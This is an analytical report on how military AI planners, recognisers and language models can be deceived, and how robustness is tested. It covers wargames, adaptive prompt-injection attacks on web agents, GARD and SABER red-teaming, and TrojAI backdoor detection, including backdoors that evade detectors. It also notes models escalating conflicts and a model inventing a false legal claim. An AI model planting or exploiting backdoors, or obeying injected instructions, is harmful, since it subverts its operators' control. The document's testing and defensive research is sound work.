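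A planner can score 100% for validity and still be easy to exploit. Suppose a convoy delivers 10 tonnes by the northern road and 8 by the slower southern one, and loses everything if it meets an ambush. The enemy can ambush only one road. "Take the northern road" is a valid plan every day, but once the enemy learns that the planner always recommends it, the convoy delivers nothing. A planner that chose north at random four times in nine would deliver 4.4 tonnes on average wherever the enemy waited:

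ambush in the north: 5/9 × 8 = 4.4; ambush in the south: 4/9 × 10 = 4.4.

No other mix guarantees more, so always choosing north has an exploitability of 4.4 tonnes a trip. An evaluator who checks one plan at a time will miss this weakness because it lies in the pattern of choices.

### Language models as planners

A language model can draft a plan from written reports without special training in a wargame, but it may also accept a false report because it reads like a true one. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models as military decision-makers in 136 scenarios, then removed some of the information or contradicted it with reports from sources that looked credible. When 40% of the intelligence was contradictory, the score of the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to pick one version of events arbitrarily and ignore the conflict instead of weighing the sources or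 recommending caution.

Contradictory reports would make any planner perform worse, so that drop isn't entirely due to flaws in the model. If a flawless planner could score only 0.60 on the same reports, 0.24 of the 0.36-point drop would come from the information and 0.12 from the model's choices. The fact that models ignored the conflict is better evidence of a flaw than the drop is, because the contradiction was in their input. Stronger models released since then may handle contradictions better.

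A cautious staff that receives conflicting reports will wait or spread its forces, but a model that settles on one version may commit everything to it. If a true and a false report are equally plausible and the model chooses between them arbitrarily, a deceiver who meant only to cause confusion would fully mislead it half the time. If the model regularly preferred the more detailed report, for example, the deceiver could improve those odds by adding detail to the false one.

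The models made a different error when the researchers hid data about terrain and nearby civilians but left troop numbers visible. They often just compared the numbers. Context can therefore mislead a model without containing anything false. A defender who hid a river crossing from the enemy but left its own small troop numbers in view might draw an attack onto ground where numbers matter little. The test did not include an opponent who tried this.

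Other research suggests that models have habitual responses to crises. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that language models can escalate conflicts disproportionately, and warns against overconfidence in the models. Park and colleagues describe later simulations in which leading models played the heads of opposing nations and responded strategically to each other. Such a model may reason well about its opponent and still be predictable. If a planner usually recommends heavy retaliation for a small provocation, an opponent could stage such a provocation to draw forces away from the real attack. The escalation studies make this plausible, but they do not show that anyone could do it reliably.

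Language models also weaken the objection about practice games. According to the former official quoted by CNN, many government chatbots may be close copies of commercial ones. An opponent with access to the same commercial model can describe a situation to it a thousand times and count the answers. If it recommends the northern road 900 times, the real planner may well recommend it too. The rehearsal is imperfect because the opponent does not know the real system's instructions, secret records or further training, any of which could change the answer.

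### ARL Battlespace

The US Army Research Laboratory has tried to build deception into the game in which planners learn. Hung, Hare and colleagues (2022), in *Final Report of DEVCOM ARL Director’s Future Ventures (FY21)*, describe ARL Battlespace, a wargame in which teams of people and AI agents fight one another over a network. The researchers judged existing AI "woefully inadequate" for complex military decisions. Much of AI's recent progress had come from games such as chess and Go, where players can see the full state of play and deception matters little.

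The scenarios leave out most details of terrain so that the agents face more decisions involving cooperation and deceit. This makes it easier to study reasoning about an opponent, but leaves open whether an agent that learns to spot a bluff on a simplified map could do so with real sensor reports. One scenario requires an AI to work out what the other side believes. Two others involve deception on computer networks, and one of these includes a honeypot, a fake system that attracts intruders.

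In a pilot experiment, the team recorded people's games, modelled how the players' actions changed with the type of game, and trained a simple AI agent on the human examples. In their summary, they say only that the first results "illustrate the potential" of the approach. An agent that imitates people may also copy their predictable habits, which an opponent could exploit without knowing anything about the software.

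The team suggested that in uncertain situations a decision aid may help more by showing a range of nearly optimal solutions than by naming a single best one. They wanted people and software to explore complex decisions together, but a range of options can also make a commander harder to exploit, because the commander can vary the choice among plans of similar merit without losing much. This helps only if the commander does vary it, because an enemy can learn to expect the option at the top of the list.

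## What wargames and exercises show about dependence on sensors

Armed forces were testing whole staffs against a thinking enemy long before they tested software that way. In a wargame or exercise, an opposing force plays the enemy and tries to win within the rules, often by attacking the sensors and networks the other side relies on.

Sensor dependence is the degree to which a force's performance falls when its sensors or data links fail or mislead. A simple measure is:

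sensor dependence = 1 − (performance with sensors degraded ÷ performance with sensors working)

Suppose one brigade destroys 60 targets a day with its network running and 30 when the enemy jams it. It loses half its kills, so its dependence is 50%. A second brigade destroys 50 targets a day with its network running and 45 when jammed. Its dependence is only 10%, and it destroys more targets than the first brigade when both are jammed.

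A blind spot is a class of objects or behaviour that a system does not register even when it works as designed. The Squad X detector did not register somersaulting Marines, and jamming it would not have revealed the problem. A tester can measure a system's dependence on a sensor by switching the sensor off, but to find a blind spot, the tester has to think of something the system might miss and present it.

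The kind of test also limits what anyone can learn from it:

| | What is real | What rules or computers supply | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wargame | The players' decisions | Movement, detection and losses | What people decide when they are given a certain picture |
| Live exercise | People, vehicles, radios and jamming | Usually the effects of weapons | How units cope when equipment fails or an enemy interferes |
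| Technical trial | One system and the inputs it receives | The task and the scoring | How often that system errs in those conditions |

The people who write a wargame's rules decide in advance whether a decoy fools a radar, so playing the game cannot show that it would. In technical trials such as the DASH experiments, researchers can count a planner's errors but cannot measure how a commander under attack would respond to them.

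### Millennium Challenge 2002

The most famous defeat of a high-technology force in a wargame took place in July 2002, during a three-week exercise called Millennium Challenge. U.S. Joint Forces Command, which then developed new ways of fighting for all the American services, ran the exercise. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people and 42 linked computer models, according to *Millennium Challenge 2002* (Myers, 2002), by an analyst at the command. The scenario was a war in the Gulf in 2007. A "Blue" team of 350 played the Americans. A "Red" team of 90, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper, played a regional power resembling Iran or Iraq (Zenko, 2015, *Millennium Challenge*).

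Blue was testing the idea that superior knowledge of an enemy allows a quick victory. Its main tool was the operational net assessment, which combined reports from separate intelligence systems and was meant to predict how the enemy would react to each American action. In the Pentagon transcript *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), General Buck Kernan, who led the command, said his staff had built the assessment "through human means". No learned AI was involved, so the game is evidence about people who trusted their sensors, not about errors in a trained model.

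Van Riper assumed that Blue could intercept anything electronic. *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, his report that the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, describes his methods (Van Riper, 2002). Couriers carried the most sensitive messages. Control towers signaled aircraft preparing for take-off with flashing lights instead of the usual radio calls. Cell phones and satellite links carried only routine messages, in code. His subordinates knew his intentions and could act without further orders.

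These methods exploited Blue's dependence on intercepted signals. Blue's database described how Red communicated, yet Blue went on relying on its usual technical countermeasures. Some of the staff controlling the game made the same mistake, assuming that Red would switch to phones and satellites once Blue had destroyed its main communications, as an American force might. Detailed briefings later corrected them.

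Couriers are slow. At 60 kilometres an hour, a rider takes 20 minutes to cover 20 kilometres, so a question and its answer take 40 minutes. A U.S. Naval Institute article from October 2002 argued that couriers suit an attack planned in advance, but that an enemy with working radios should be able to outpace them once the fighting starts.

### A pattern that seemed normal

According to a leak reported in the same article, Red's vessels, presumably small boats, repeated a pattern of activity until the approaching Americans took it for normal. One day the daily call to prayer on government radio included a code word, and the boats attacked. The Soviet Union had used a similar method in 1968, when it invaded Czechoslovakia under cover of an exercise.

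The story of the boats rests on that leak, and Van Riper's report lists small boats among the means that had "minimal effects". But the report contains firmer evidence that Blue overlooked preparations in plain view. On 26 July about two-thirds of the aircraft assigned to Red's attack flew a rehearsal over land, and Van Riper saw no reaction. In an intelligence summary dated 15 July, Blue's analysts had already noted groups of aircraft practising over water, which they judged consistent with training to make missiles from the surface and the air reach an important American ship at almost the same time. Blue's sensors had recorded the preparations and its analysts had understood their purpose, but the staff did not expect an attack.

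Repetition can mislead any observer who judges by frequency. If boats have come out 30 times without attacking, a standard estimate of the chance that they will attack next time is (0 + 1) ÷ (30 + 2), or about 3%. Likewise, a model trained on those 30 outings to flag unusual movements would treat the next one as normal until the boats did something new. In a narrow strait, that might leave the ships only minutes to respond.

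Red followed a second American amphibious group through the strait early on 27 July and then struck first. It fired missiles from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence. The attack lasted five or ten minutes and saturated the fleet's defences. NOVA's *The Immutable Nature of War* put the loss at 16 ships, while Zenko counted 19, including the aircraft carrier.

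### The restart and the dispute over it

The controllers refloated most of the fleet and ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper's report, they arrived at this number by working out how many ships Blue needed to continue.

Kernan had a practical reason to restart. Paratroopers and Marines were waiting to make real landings in the United States, and their C-17 transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. He argued that Van Riper had treated an experiment as a contest. An experiment has to reach the events it was set up to study, even if an enemy would have prevented them.

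The controllers then restricted Red much more tightly. From 29 July, only Blue could start a fight at night. Red had to switch on some of its air-defence radars so that Blue could strike them, and Zenko adds that Red was not allowed to fire on the transport aircraft. The controllers refused Van Riper's request to use chemical weapons. Later they ordered Red's troops to surrender two of four disputed islands, because Blue could not gather enough force to take all four. Van Riper gave up command after six days and stayed on as an adviser. The command conceded in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that Red's freedom was eventually "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted".

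The more serious challenge to Van Riper's victory concerns the simulation. Kernan explained that the real ships had to keep to assigned lanes near the American coast. When they entered those lanes, the software moved their simulated counterparts close to Red's shore, whereas the Navy would normally have stayed beyond the horizon. The organisers had also switched off the ships' simulated self-defence systems because they had been shooting at civilian traffic. Both problems would have helped Red by making the ships easier to find and hit.

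Naval Gazing's *Millennium Challenge 2002* (2018), a critical account on a naval history blog, argues that not resetting the game after such errors would have been foolish. It also reports the naval analyst Stuart Slade's claim that Van Riper gave himself forces he did not have, and that his boats would have sunk under the weight of their missiles. The blogger says he cannot establish which version is true, and notes that the 752-page official report does not blame the loss on software faults.

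The declassified papers show that one modelling fault had little effect on the number of ships Blue lost. The fault had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft, and the organisers discovered it after a retired naval officer with 30 years of experience had assessed the damage to each ship. The officer then removed every hit by those missiles and found that only one more ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, would have survived. He did not correct for the ships' positions or the missing self-defence systems, so the combined effect of the faults is unknown.

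Red's attack surprised Blue's staff, however many ships it sank. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiment, said in the Pentagon briefing that the net assessment was supposed to let Blue "see all, know all", and that "obviously, it failed". He could follow both sides, and he saw before Red struck that Blue's staff had no idea what was coming. Blue's commander did sense it, apparently from talking to other commanders. Cash added that the organisers had made the staff use the new tools without changing how it planned, which may explain part of the failure. His testimony is strong evidence because he had developed the concepts being tested and had good reason to defend them.

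### The National Training Center in 2026

American brigades still face a dedicated opposing force at the National Training Center in the Mojave Desert, the same regiment whose hunt for command posts Dolan described. It fights eight to ten mock battles a year with simulated weapons and real jamming. In Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’’*, published in early 2026, the regiment's officers reported "an over-reliance on technology" among visiting units.

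Army doctrine gives each unit four ways to communicate: primary, alternate, contingency and emergency. When jamming cuts the primary network, commanders lose the digital map that shows friendly and enemy positions in near-real time, and have to rely on text messages or noisy radio calls. Reports take longer to travel up and down the chain of command, decisions slow down, and companies attack separately instead of together.

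Lanchester's square law shows how much an attacker can lose through poor coordination alone. Suppose three companies attack two of equal quality. If all three attack together, they win with the strength of √(3² − 2²) = 2.2 companies left. If they arrive one at a time, the defenders destroy all three in turn and finish with the strength of √(2² − 1 − 1 − 1) = 1 company. The law exaggerates the effect in broken country, but officers at the training centre describe the same thing happening.

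The opposing force also finds the frequencies that visiting units use for their drones and watches the video. Inexperienced operators leave their own coordinates on the display, which is enough for a simulated strike on them. The drone's camera is working in these cases, but the unit is exposed because the enemy can read its video link.

The regiment now also uses generative AI to produce false orders and imitate the voices of visiting commanders, using recordings of speeches and ceremonies from the internet. Colonel Kevin Black, the regiment's commander, said that "we've tested it successfully here", but the article does not report how many soldiers obeyed a false order or what they did as a result. These forgeries target people, and would deceive a learned system only if it took the orders as input.

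The regiment had a wide range of jammers, including copies of powerful Russian ones, but could not cut visiting units' communications completely. An improved satellite link for battalion headquarters and above was particularly hard to jam, and lower units usually had a backup that worked. Jamming still hurt the visiting units because switching took time and some commanders did not know what to do without their usual tools. Black's own troops have the same digital maps but practise constantly with all four networks, and he says losing one does not slow them down. Backup communications therefore seem to help mainly those who train with them.

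This is good evidence of dependence on networks but much weaker evidence of errors in perception, since the soldiers had trouble because their digital maps disappeared, not because the maps were wrong. The officers have watched dozens of brigades, so their general impression is fairly reliable, but they have an interest in their own unit's reputation and gave no figures for how much slower decisions became.

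### Decoy guns at Zhurihe

An exercise at China's Zhurihe training ground involved something closer to an error of perception. In Chinese exercises the colours are reversed, so Red is China's own side and Blue plays the enemy. Blue opened fire at night on what it took for Red's artillery, and its strikes appeared to destroy one battery after another. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its firing units.

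Red's commander said he had spread decoy guns across the range, along with "professional stand-ins" that reproduced the signatures of units and troops. According to Defense One, they fooled Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting. Each shot at a decoy revealed the position of the gun that fired it. Dolan recommends using a dummy command post the same way.

The result leaves the role of the AI unclear. Officers looking at the same false signatures might also have opened fire and exposed Blue's guns just as much. Judging the AI's effect would require knowing how many decoys there were, how many the software labelled as guns, and how many human analysts rejected. The account gives none of these numbers, nor a date. It comes from the Chinese military, and the main witness is the winning commander on China's side. Controllers decided which guns counted as destroyed. The exercise is reasonable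 evidence that Chinese units practise deceiving automated targeting, but poor evidence of how often they would succeed.

The US Army describes a similar method of its own in Project Flytrap, a series of exercises centred on drones and defences against them. It uses drones to provoke the enemy into switching on its radars. A radar must transmit to detect anything, but transmitting gives away its position to anyone with a suitable receiver. The method exploits the enemy's dependence on the sensor, so it can work even when the radar makes no mistake and its operator identifies the drone correctly.

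### Rules that decide the answer

The year before Millennium Challenge, the same command ran a wargame called Unified Vision, in which Van Riper also played the enemy. He hid 21 ballistic missiles deep underground. The controllers told him that Blue had destroyed all of them, though Blue's commander never knew where they were. According to Zenko, the organisers had assumed that future American sensors would find the missiles, and the command then told Congress that the game had supported its concepts.

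That assumption was extreme. If sensors found each missile 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of finding all 21 would be 0.9²¹, or 11%. At 50%, it would be about one in two million. The organisers' choice of figure would largely have determined whether hiding worked, and nothing the players did could have shown that the figure was wrong.

Similarly, during Millennium Challenge itself, Blue's surveillance could not find Red's commander, whom Blue was trying to kill, although the simulation contained his position from 1 August. From 5 August the controllers therefore scripted his location each day, until a raid killed him on the 9th as planned. Anyone who counted the raid as a success for Blue's intelligence would have wrongly concluded that the search had worked, when its failure was probably the most informative result.

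Generous assumptions about equipment had a similar effect. Van Riper calculated that Blue fired 67 more missile-defence interceptors than the Navy could have owned in 2007, even if the first 50 had arrived a year early. He concluded that nobody should draw lessons from Blue's success against ballistic missiles. Such distortions are much older than computers. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, Japanese officers lost several aircraft carriers in a wargame of their plan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's article, the umpires cancelled the sinkings to spare their superiors' feelings, and the Americans then sank the ships in the battle.

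Most large games also run only once. A tactic that works 20% of the time may happen to work in that one game, and observers could not tell it from a tactic that always works. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. Nine successes in nine attempts would rule out rates below 72%, if the attempts were independent and the tactic stayed the same. A training centre that fights several battles a year could collect that many results. Millennium Challenge took two years to prepare, and nobody replayed Red's first strike with the faults corrected.

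A single run can still refute a claim that something will always work. Joint Forces Command hoped that its assessment would reveal the enemy's intentions, and one surprise attack showed that it might not. Blue's later victories were not evidence to the contrary, because the controllers had removed Red's chance to surprise Blue again. In this respect, an enemy that is free to choose its own moves is more useful than a realistic simulation, which contains only what the organisers put into it. Such an enemy can expose assumptions that the organisers did not know they had made.

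Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check any of this. In *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes*, the journalist Jones says he asked for Van Riper's report in 2013 and received a partly blacked-out copy eleven years later, after five government bodies had reviewed it. Until then the public had leaks, interviews and the command's own account. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the experiment "the most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date", and according to Jones it rates the loss of the carrier group as only "moderately unsuccessful". Van Riper told Jones that some of the lessons "were never shared". It is reasonable to hide a real weakness from an enemy, but doing so also hides it from other planners who may be repeating the mistake.

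Surprising results also get more publicity. Exercises in which decoys fail and the stronger side wins seldom make the news, so the famous cases cannot show how often deception works. Public accounts of the three exercises described most fully here also come mainly from the side that did the deceiving: Van Riper, the regiment in the Mojave and Red's commander at Zhurihe.

### An AI plays Russia

A machine could play the enemy many times at little cost, which would ease the shortage of runs. It might also try moves that no staff officer would consider. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a test of such an opponent by George Mason University's National Security Institute in November 2025. Fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0, already an old model by then. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform with a naval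 escort had anchored inside Norway's economic zone near Svalbard, and the players had to decide what it was and how to respond.

The institute's prompt gave the model a list of Russian priorities and assigned weights to institutions such as the defence and foreign ministries. On each turn the model had to weigh these against the risk of escalation and produce one national decision. When Norway tried to board the platform, the model had Russia send armed coast guard ships to block the way, protest to the UN Security Council and ban exports of Arctic crude oil. It also had Russia release staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression, and begin undersea operations that Russia could deny.

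The model put pressure on weak points in how the allies made decisions together, and a planner could usefully prepare for these. The staged footage and the UN protest split the players between those who wanted to keep pressing and those who feared losing the public argument. An invented legal claim to the area led to a debate about how to answer a plausible falsehood. But no human team played Russia for comparison, so the game cannot show that the model found anything people would have missed.

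Some of the model's moves were mistakes. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on the 1974 convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms for Russian liquefied natural gas, which Poland does not buy from Russia. Wolfe counts the invented legal framework as effective pressure and the misuse of the convention as a factual error, although the two appear to be the same move. A real government might well make a false legal claim on purpose. Players who cannot tell a deliberate lie from a model's error may learn to expect bluffs that no Russian official would try, or to dismiss a real bluff as an error.

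Four specialists on Russia reviewed the game and thought the AI played too reasonably. It never made a nuclear threat, used a leader's personal back channel or reacted out of proportion. It raised pressure step by step, sometimes regardless of what NATO did. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and did not mention humiliation, pride or President Putin's own willingness to take risks.

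The prompt's small adjustments help explain why the model's behaviour changed so little. After a NATO attack, for example, the defence ministry's weight rose by 0.1. Suppose the defence ministry starts with a weight of 0.3 and the foreign ministry has the other 0.7. The defence ministry scores a blockade at 6 and a missile strike at 9, while the foreign ministry scores them at 8 and 4. The blockade wins by 7.4 to 5.5. When the weights change to 0.4 and 0.6, it still wins, by 7.2 to 6.0. The defence ministry's weight would have to pass 0.57 for the strike to win. A language model does not follow such sums exactly, but a designer who chooses small steps largely prevents the simulated Russia from escalating sharply.

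The organisers of Unified Vision built their belief about sensors into the rules in much the same way. A staff that practised only against this version of Russia could become very good at handling a patient, legalistic opponent but be unprepared for a reckless one. Newer models would probably make fewer errors about treaties and gas exports, but they would still show the caution that the prompt rewards, even if the game were run a thousand times. Varying the weights between runs, and adding human teams and different models, would show which reactions depend on the designer's choices.

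Even then, somebody would have to notice what the designers had left out. The institute's prompt gave weights to Russia's domestic security service and its foreign intelligence service but omitted the GRU, the military intelligence agency behind many of the country's cyberattacks and covert operations. Wolfe thinks this may be one reason the machine attempted so few such aggressive operations.

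## How resistance to deception is tested

A test of a recogniser or planner, like a wargame, can mislead if its designers leave out something a real enemy would do. Robustness is how well a system performs a stated task, in stated conditions, against a stated attacker. A claim of robustness means little unless it gives these details so that somebody can check it, as in "This detector finds trucks from 100 metres in daylight, even if the enemy repaints them but has no copy of the model." Changing the conditions can greatly change the result. RAND's patches removed nearly all detections from digital images but did not hide a jeep from a real drone.

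### Four kinds of accuracy

Average accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly when nobody interferes. Accuracy under known attacks is the share it still labels correctly after testers try a fixed list of attacks. Worst-case accuracy is the share it would label correctly under every change that the stated attacker could make. Certified accuracy is the share for which a mathematical proof shows that no such change can make the label wrong.

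An example with invented numbers shows how much these can differ. A classifier labels ten pictures of missile launchers. The gap for each picture is its score for "launcher" minus its highest score for any other label, and the ten gaps are −1, 1, 1, 1.5, 1.5, 3, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The classifier is right when the gap is above zero. For simplicity, each attack lowers the gap by the same amount in every picture.

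| Measure | Fall in the gap | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | None | 9 of 10 |
| Accuracy under known attacks | 1.2, from the best attack on the testers' list | 7 of 10 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 2, from the strongest attack the limits allow | 5 of 10 |
| Certified accuracy | 3.5, the lowest ceiling anyone can prove | 2 of 10 |

Testers seldom know the strongest possible attack, so in this example they would know only that worst-case accuracy lies between 20% and 70%. A better attack would lower the upper figure, and a better proof would raise the lower one. A proof also holds only for the type of attack it assumes, so one that covers tiny changes to every pixel does not cover branches laid across the launcher.

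Even when a detector has a high average score, an enemy can evade it without computing anything. If a detector finds 98% of launchers in open country but only 20% in towns, and 95% of the test pictures show open country, its average is about 94%. If the enemy then moves its launchers into towns, the detector finds only 20% of them.

### Attackers who adapt

Developers can raise the score on a fixed test set by repairing every failure in it, even if similar failures remain outside it. The score also doesn't predict how well a defence will perform against an enemy who looks for attacks missing from the set. If a defence stopped all 100 attacks in a set, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the enemy's attacks would succeed, but only if the enemy picked them at random from the same kinds.

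An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how the defence works and revises the attack after each failure. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) defines this precisely for AI agents that browse the web. Its non-adaptive attacker shows every agent the same kind of fixed pop-up, while its adaptive attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not the model's internal numbers, and can make up to ten attempts, seeing the response to each. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one of the ten would succeed 65% of the time, even if the attacker learned nothing from the responses.

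According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), variants of simple, known attacks regularly break the defences against adversarial examples that leading conferences publish. The paper argues that a convincing test needs the strongest possible attacker, with no artificial limit on computing power. It draws on the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

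*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on a small language model. Several defences that rarely failed against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. These defences protect software from instructions planted in text, so we can infer little from the percentages about drones and decoys. But an adaptive attack also succeeded in Go, where a retrained attacker beat the repaired KataGo.

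For some battlefields, it is too pessimistic to assume that an attacker has unlimited computing power and full feedback. The driver of a truck painted to fool drones learns only whether a drone struck it, and may not know whether software was searching for it at all. A useful test therefore reports results for attackers with different levels of knowledge and feedback, so that a commander can decide which is closest to the actual enemy.

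### GARD and SABER

DARPA created Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected only against specific, pre-defined attacks (DARPA, 2019). Two of its main tools are Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (DARPA, 2021). Armory is a testbed that runs defences against known attacks in scenarios that researchers can change. It uses the Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD developed further. The library covers attempts to fool a trained model, poison its training data, copy it, or work out what data it learned from.

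In March 2024 DARPA handed GARD's technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Shared tools let laboratories compare defences on equal terms. But a library of known attacks measures accuracy only against those attacks, so testers still have to build a new attack for each new defence.

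GARD also did not settle how much these attacks matter in the field. DARPA wrote in *SABER*, its summary of the follow-on programme, that nobody had practically demonstrated them in operational settings and that the risks to battlefield systems "remain largely unknown". The programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is building a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to test ground vehicles and drones that the armed forces could deploy within one to three years.

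The red team will have to consider effects on several sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The ground vehicle has colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and the drone has colour and thermal cameras. DARPA will also vary how much it reveals about the system, to measure how much that knowledge helps the red team. RAND measured this with tiny photographs, and SABER could show whether secrecy protects a real vehicle any better than it did in RAND's tests.

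The red team may attack more than the model. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, listed the surroundings, sensors, data pipeline and communication links as further weak points. His plan allowed four months for preparation, nine for exercises with ground vehicles, nine for exercises with drones, and a short period at the end to write up the methods.

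SABER is still under way. BAE Systems won a $3.9 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The length of Kitware's contract suggests that the full results will not arrive before 2028.

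### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

TrojAI looked for backdoors in finished models, because armed forces often buy or adapt models without seeing how they were trained. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started the programme in 2020 and has since closed it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators trained collections of clean and backdoored models. Research teams practised on a public collection, then submitted sealed programs that the evaluators ran on models the teams had never seen.

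The teams settled on two methods. One is weight analysis, which checks a model's internal numbers for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the detector has both clean and backdoored examples to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect.

In trigger inversion, a program takes each wrong answer that a backdoor might produce and searches for a small change that makes the model give that answer for many different inputs. If a small patch makes the model label pictures of tanks, trucks and buses all as "ambulance", the program has probably found a trigger. This was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes a lot of computing, and for language models there are far too many possible phrases to search.

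Both methods also flagged clean models. A model that has learned to associate cows with grass may react to a patch of grass as if it were a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. They are false alarms in a search for sabotage, but an enemy could still exploit them.

The programme measured detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round with language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1. Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst score fell to roughly 0.5.

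Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Still, the result shows that a perfect score, even on hidden test models, can be a poor guide to how a detector will perform against a slightly different backdoor. A backdoor that works only half the time can still be useful to a saboteur whose trigger will appear on hundreds of vehicles.

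Removing a backdoor without damaging the rest of the model is still an unsolved problem. TrojAI's techniques reduced the threat, but Reese and colleagues warn that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. The programme also ended without covering models with more than about seven billion parameters, reasoning models or AI agents, so it left out the models now most likely to help military staff with planning.

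### From the laboratory to an opposing force

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to conduct operational testing to determine whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions. A companion guidebook, the department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), advises on earlier tests during development.

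To test a drone's target recogniser, testers would start with a set of pictures that shares nothing with the training data and that the developers never see. The set has to include faulty inputs and conditions that the training data lacked. The testers may then test the model on its own to measure how much its accuracy falls under attack.

Next they test the model in the drone, because a good result on a laboratory computer may not hold there. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small processor, which can change its answers. Following the manual, testers also check whether operators can predict what the system will do and whether they notice when it behaves unexpectedly, which is the only protection left if a deception has fooled the software.

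The manual requires tests of survivability and lethality to include "counter-AI techniques", such as data poisoning, evasion and extracting information from the model. It does not specify how strong the attacker must be or how often it may try again, so a test team could meet the requirement with a fixed list of attacks.

The last stage is a field exercise against an opposing force that has decoys, jammers and AI. The US Army's regiment in the Mojave already jams visiting brigades and imitates their commanders. Defense One recommended giving such units AI-enabled reconnaissance and deception kits, and placing both real and fake targets in every major exercise. To measure deception, the organisers would have to record what the software reported at each decoy, what the operator believed and what the unit then did. They would also need to do some runs without the software and let the opposing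 force change its methods between runs.

Chinese military writers put more emphasis on the officers. In April 2025 *PLA Daily* called for deception scenarios in command simulations, so that commanders practise spotting and overruling bad advice from a machine. Instructors can then see who overrode a wrong recommendation and ask why. A unit that passed such a test would be harder to deceive even if its software had not improved.

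### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, requires a weapon to demonstrate its performance "under realistic conditions", according to the Department of Defense. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the weapon's controls must also be readily understandable to trained operators. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

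A Senate committee has approved a bill that would write more of this into law. It would make the Pentagon's test office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work "against adaptive adversaries", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Testing against a fixed list of attacks would not meet that requirement, but the office would need enough staff to enforce it.

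The testing manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, because the procedures for testing them were not mature in 2024. It therefore does not cover language models that draft courses of action or planners that learn by playing against themselves, as KataGo did.

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which its members adopted in 2021, are more general. They call for testing the safety, security and robustness of AI applications throughout their life cycles, but they set no pass mark and do not specify what kind of attacker to test against.

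### Who is left to run the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether new American weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff and end its contractor support within seven days. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The report's breakdown adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the original number at 126.

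The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing or ended, but the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes to oversee, or had programmes outside their expertise. They particularly noted a lack of expertise in electronic warfare, which examiners need to judge tests that involve jamming and spoofing. GAO warned of a higher risk that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults, but it did not identify a case in which this had happened.

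The office also has limited authority over equipment that the armed services buy through a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110 such efforts, and its staff feared that the services might use this route to avoid operational testing. New AI systems that need frequent updates are natural candidates for fast purchase, although the figures do not include how many of the 110 efforts contain AI.

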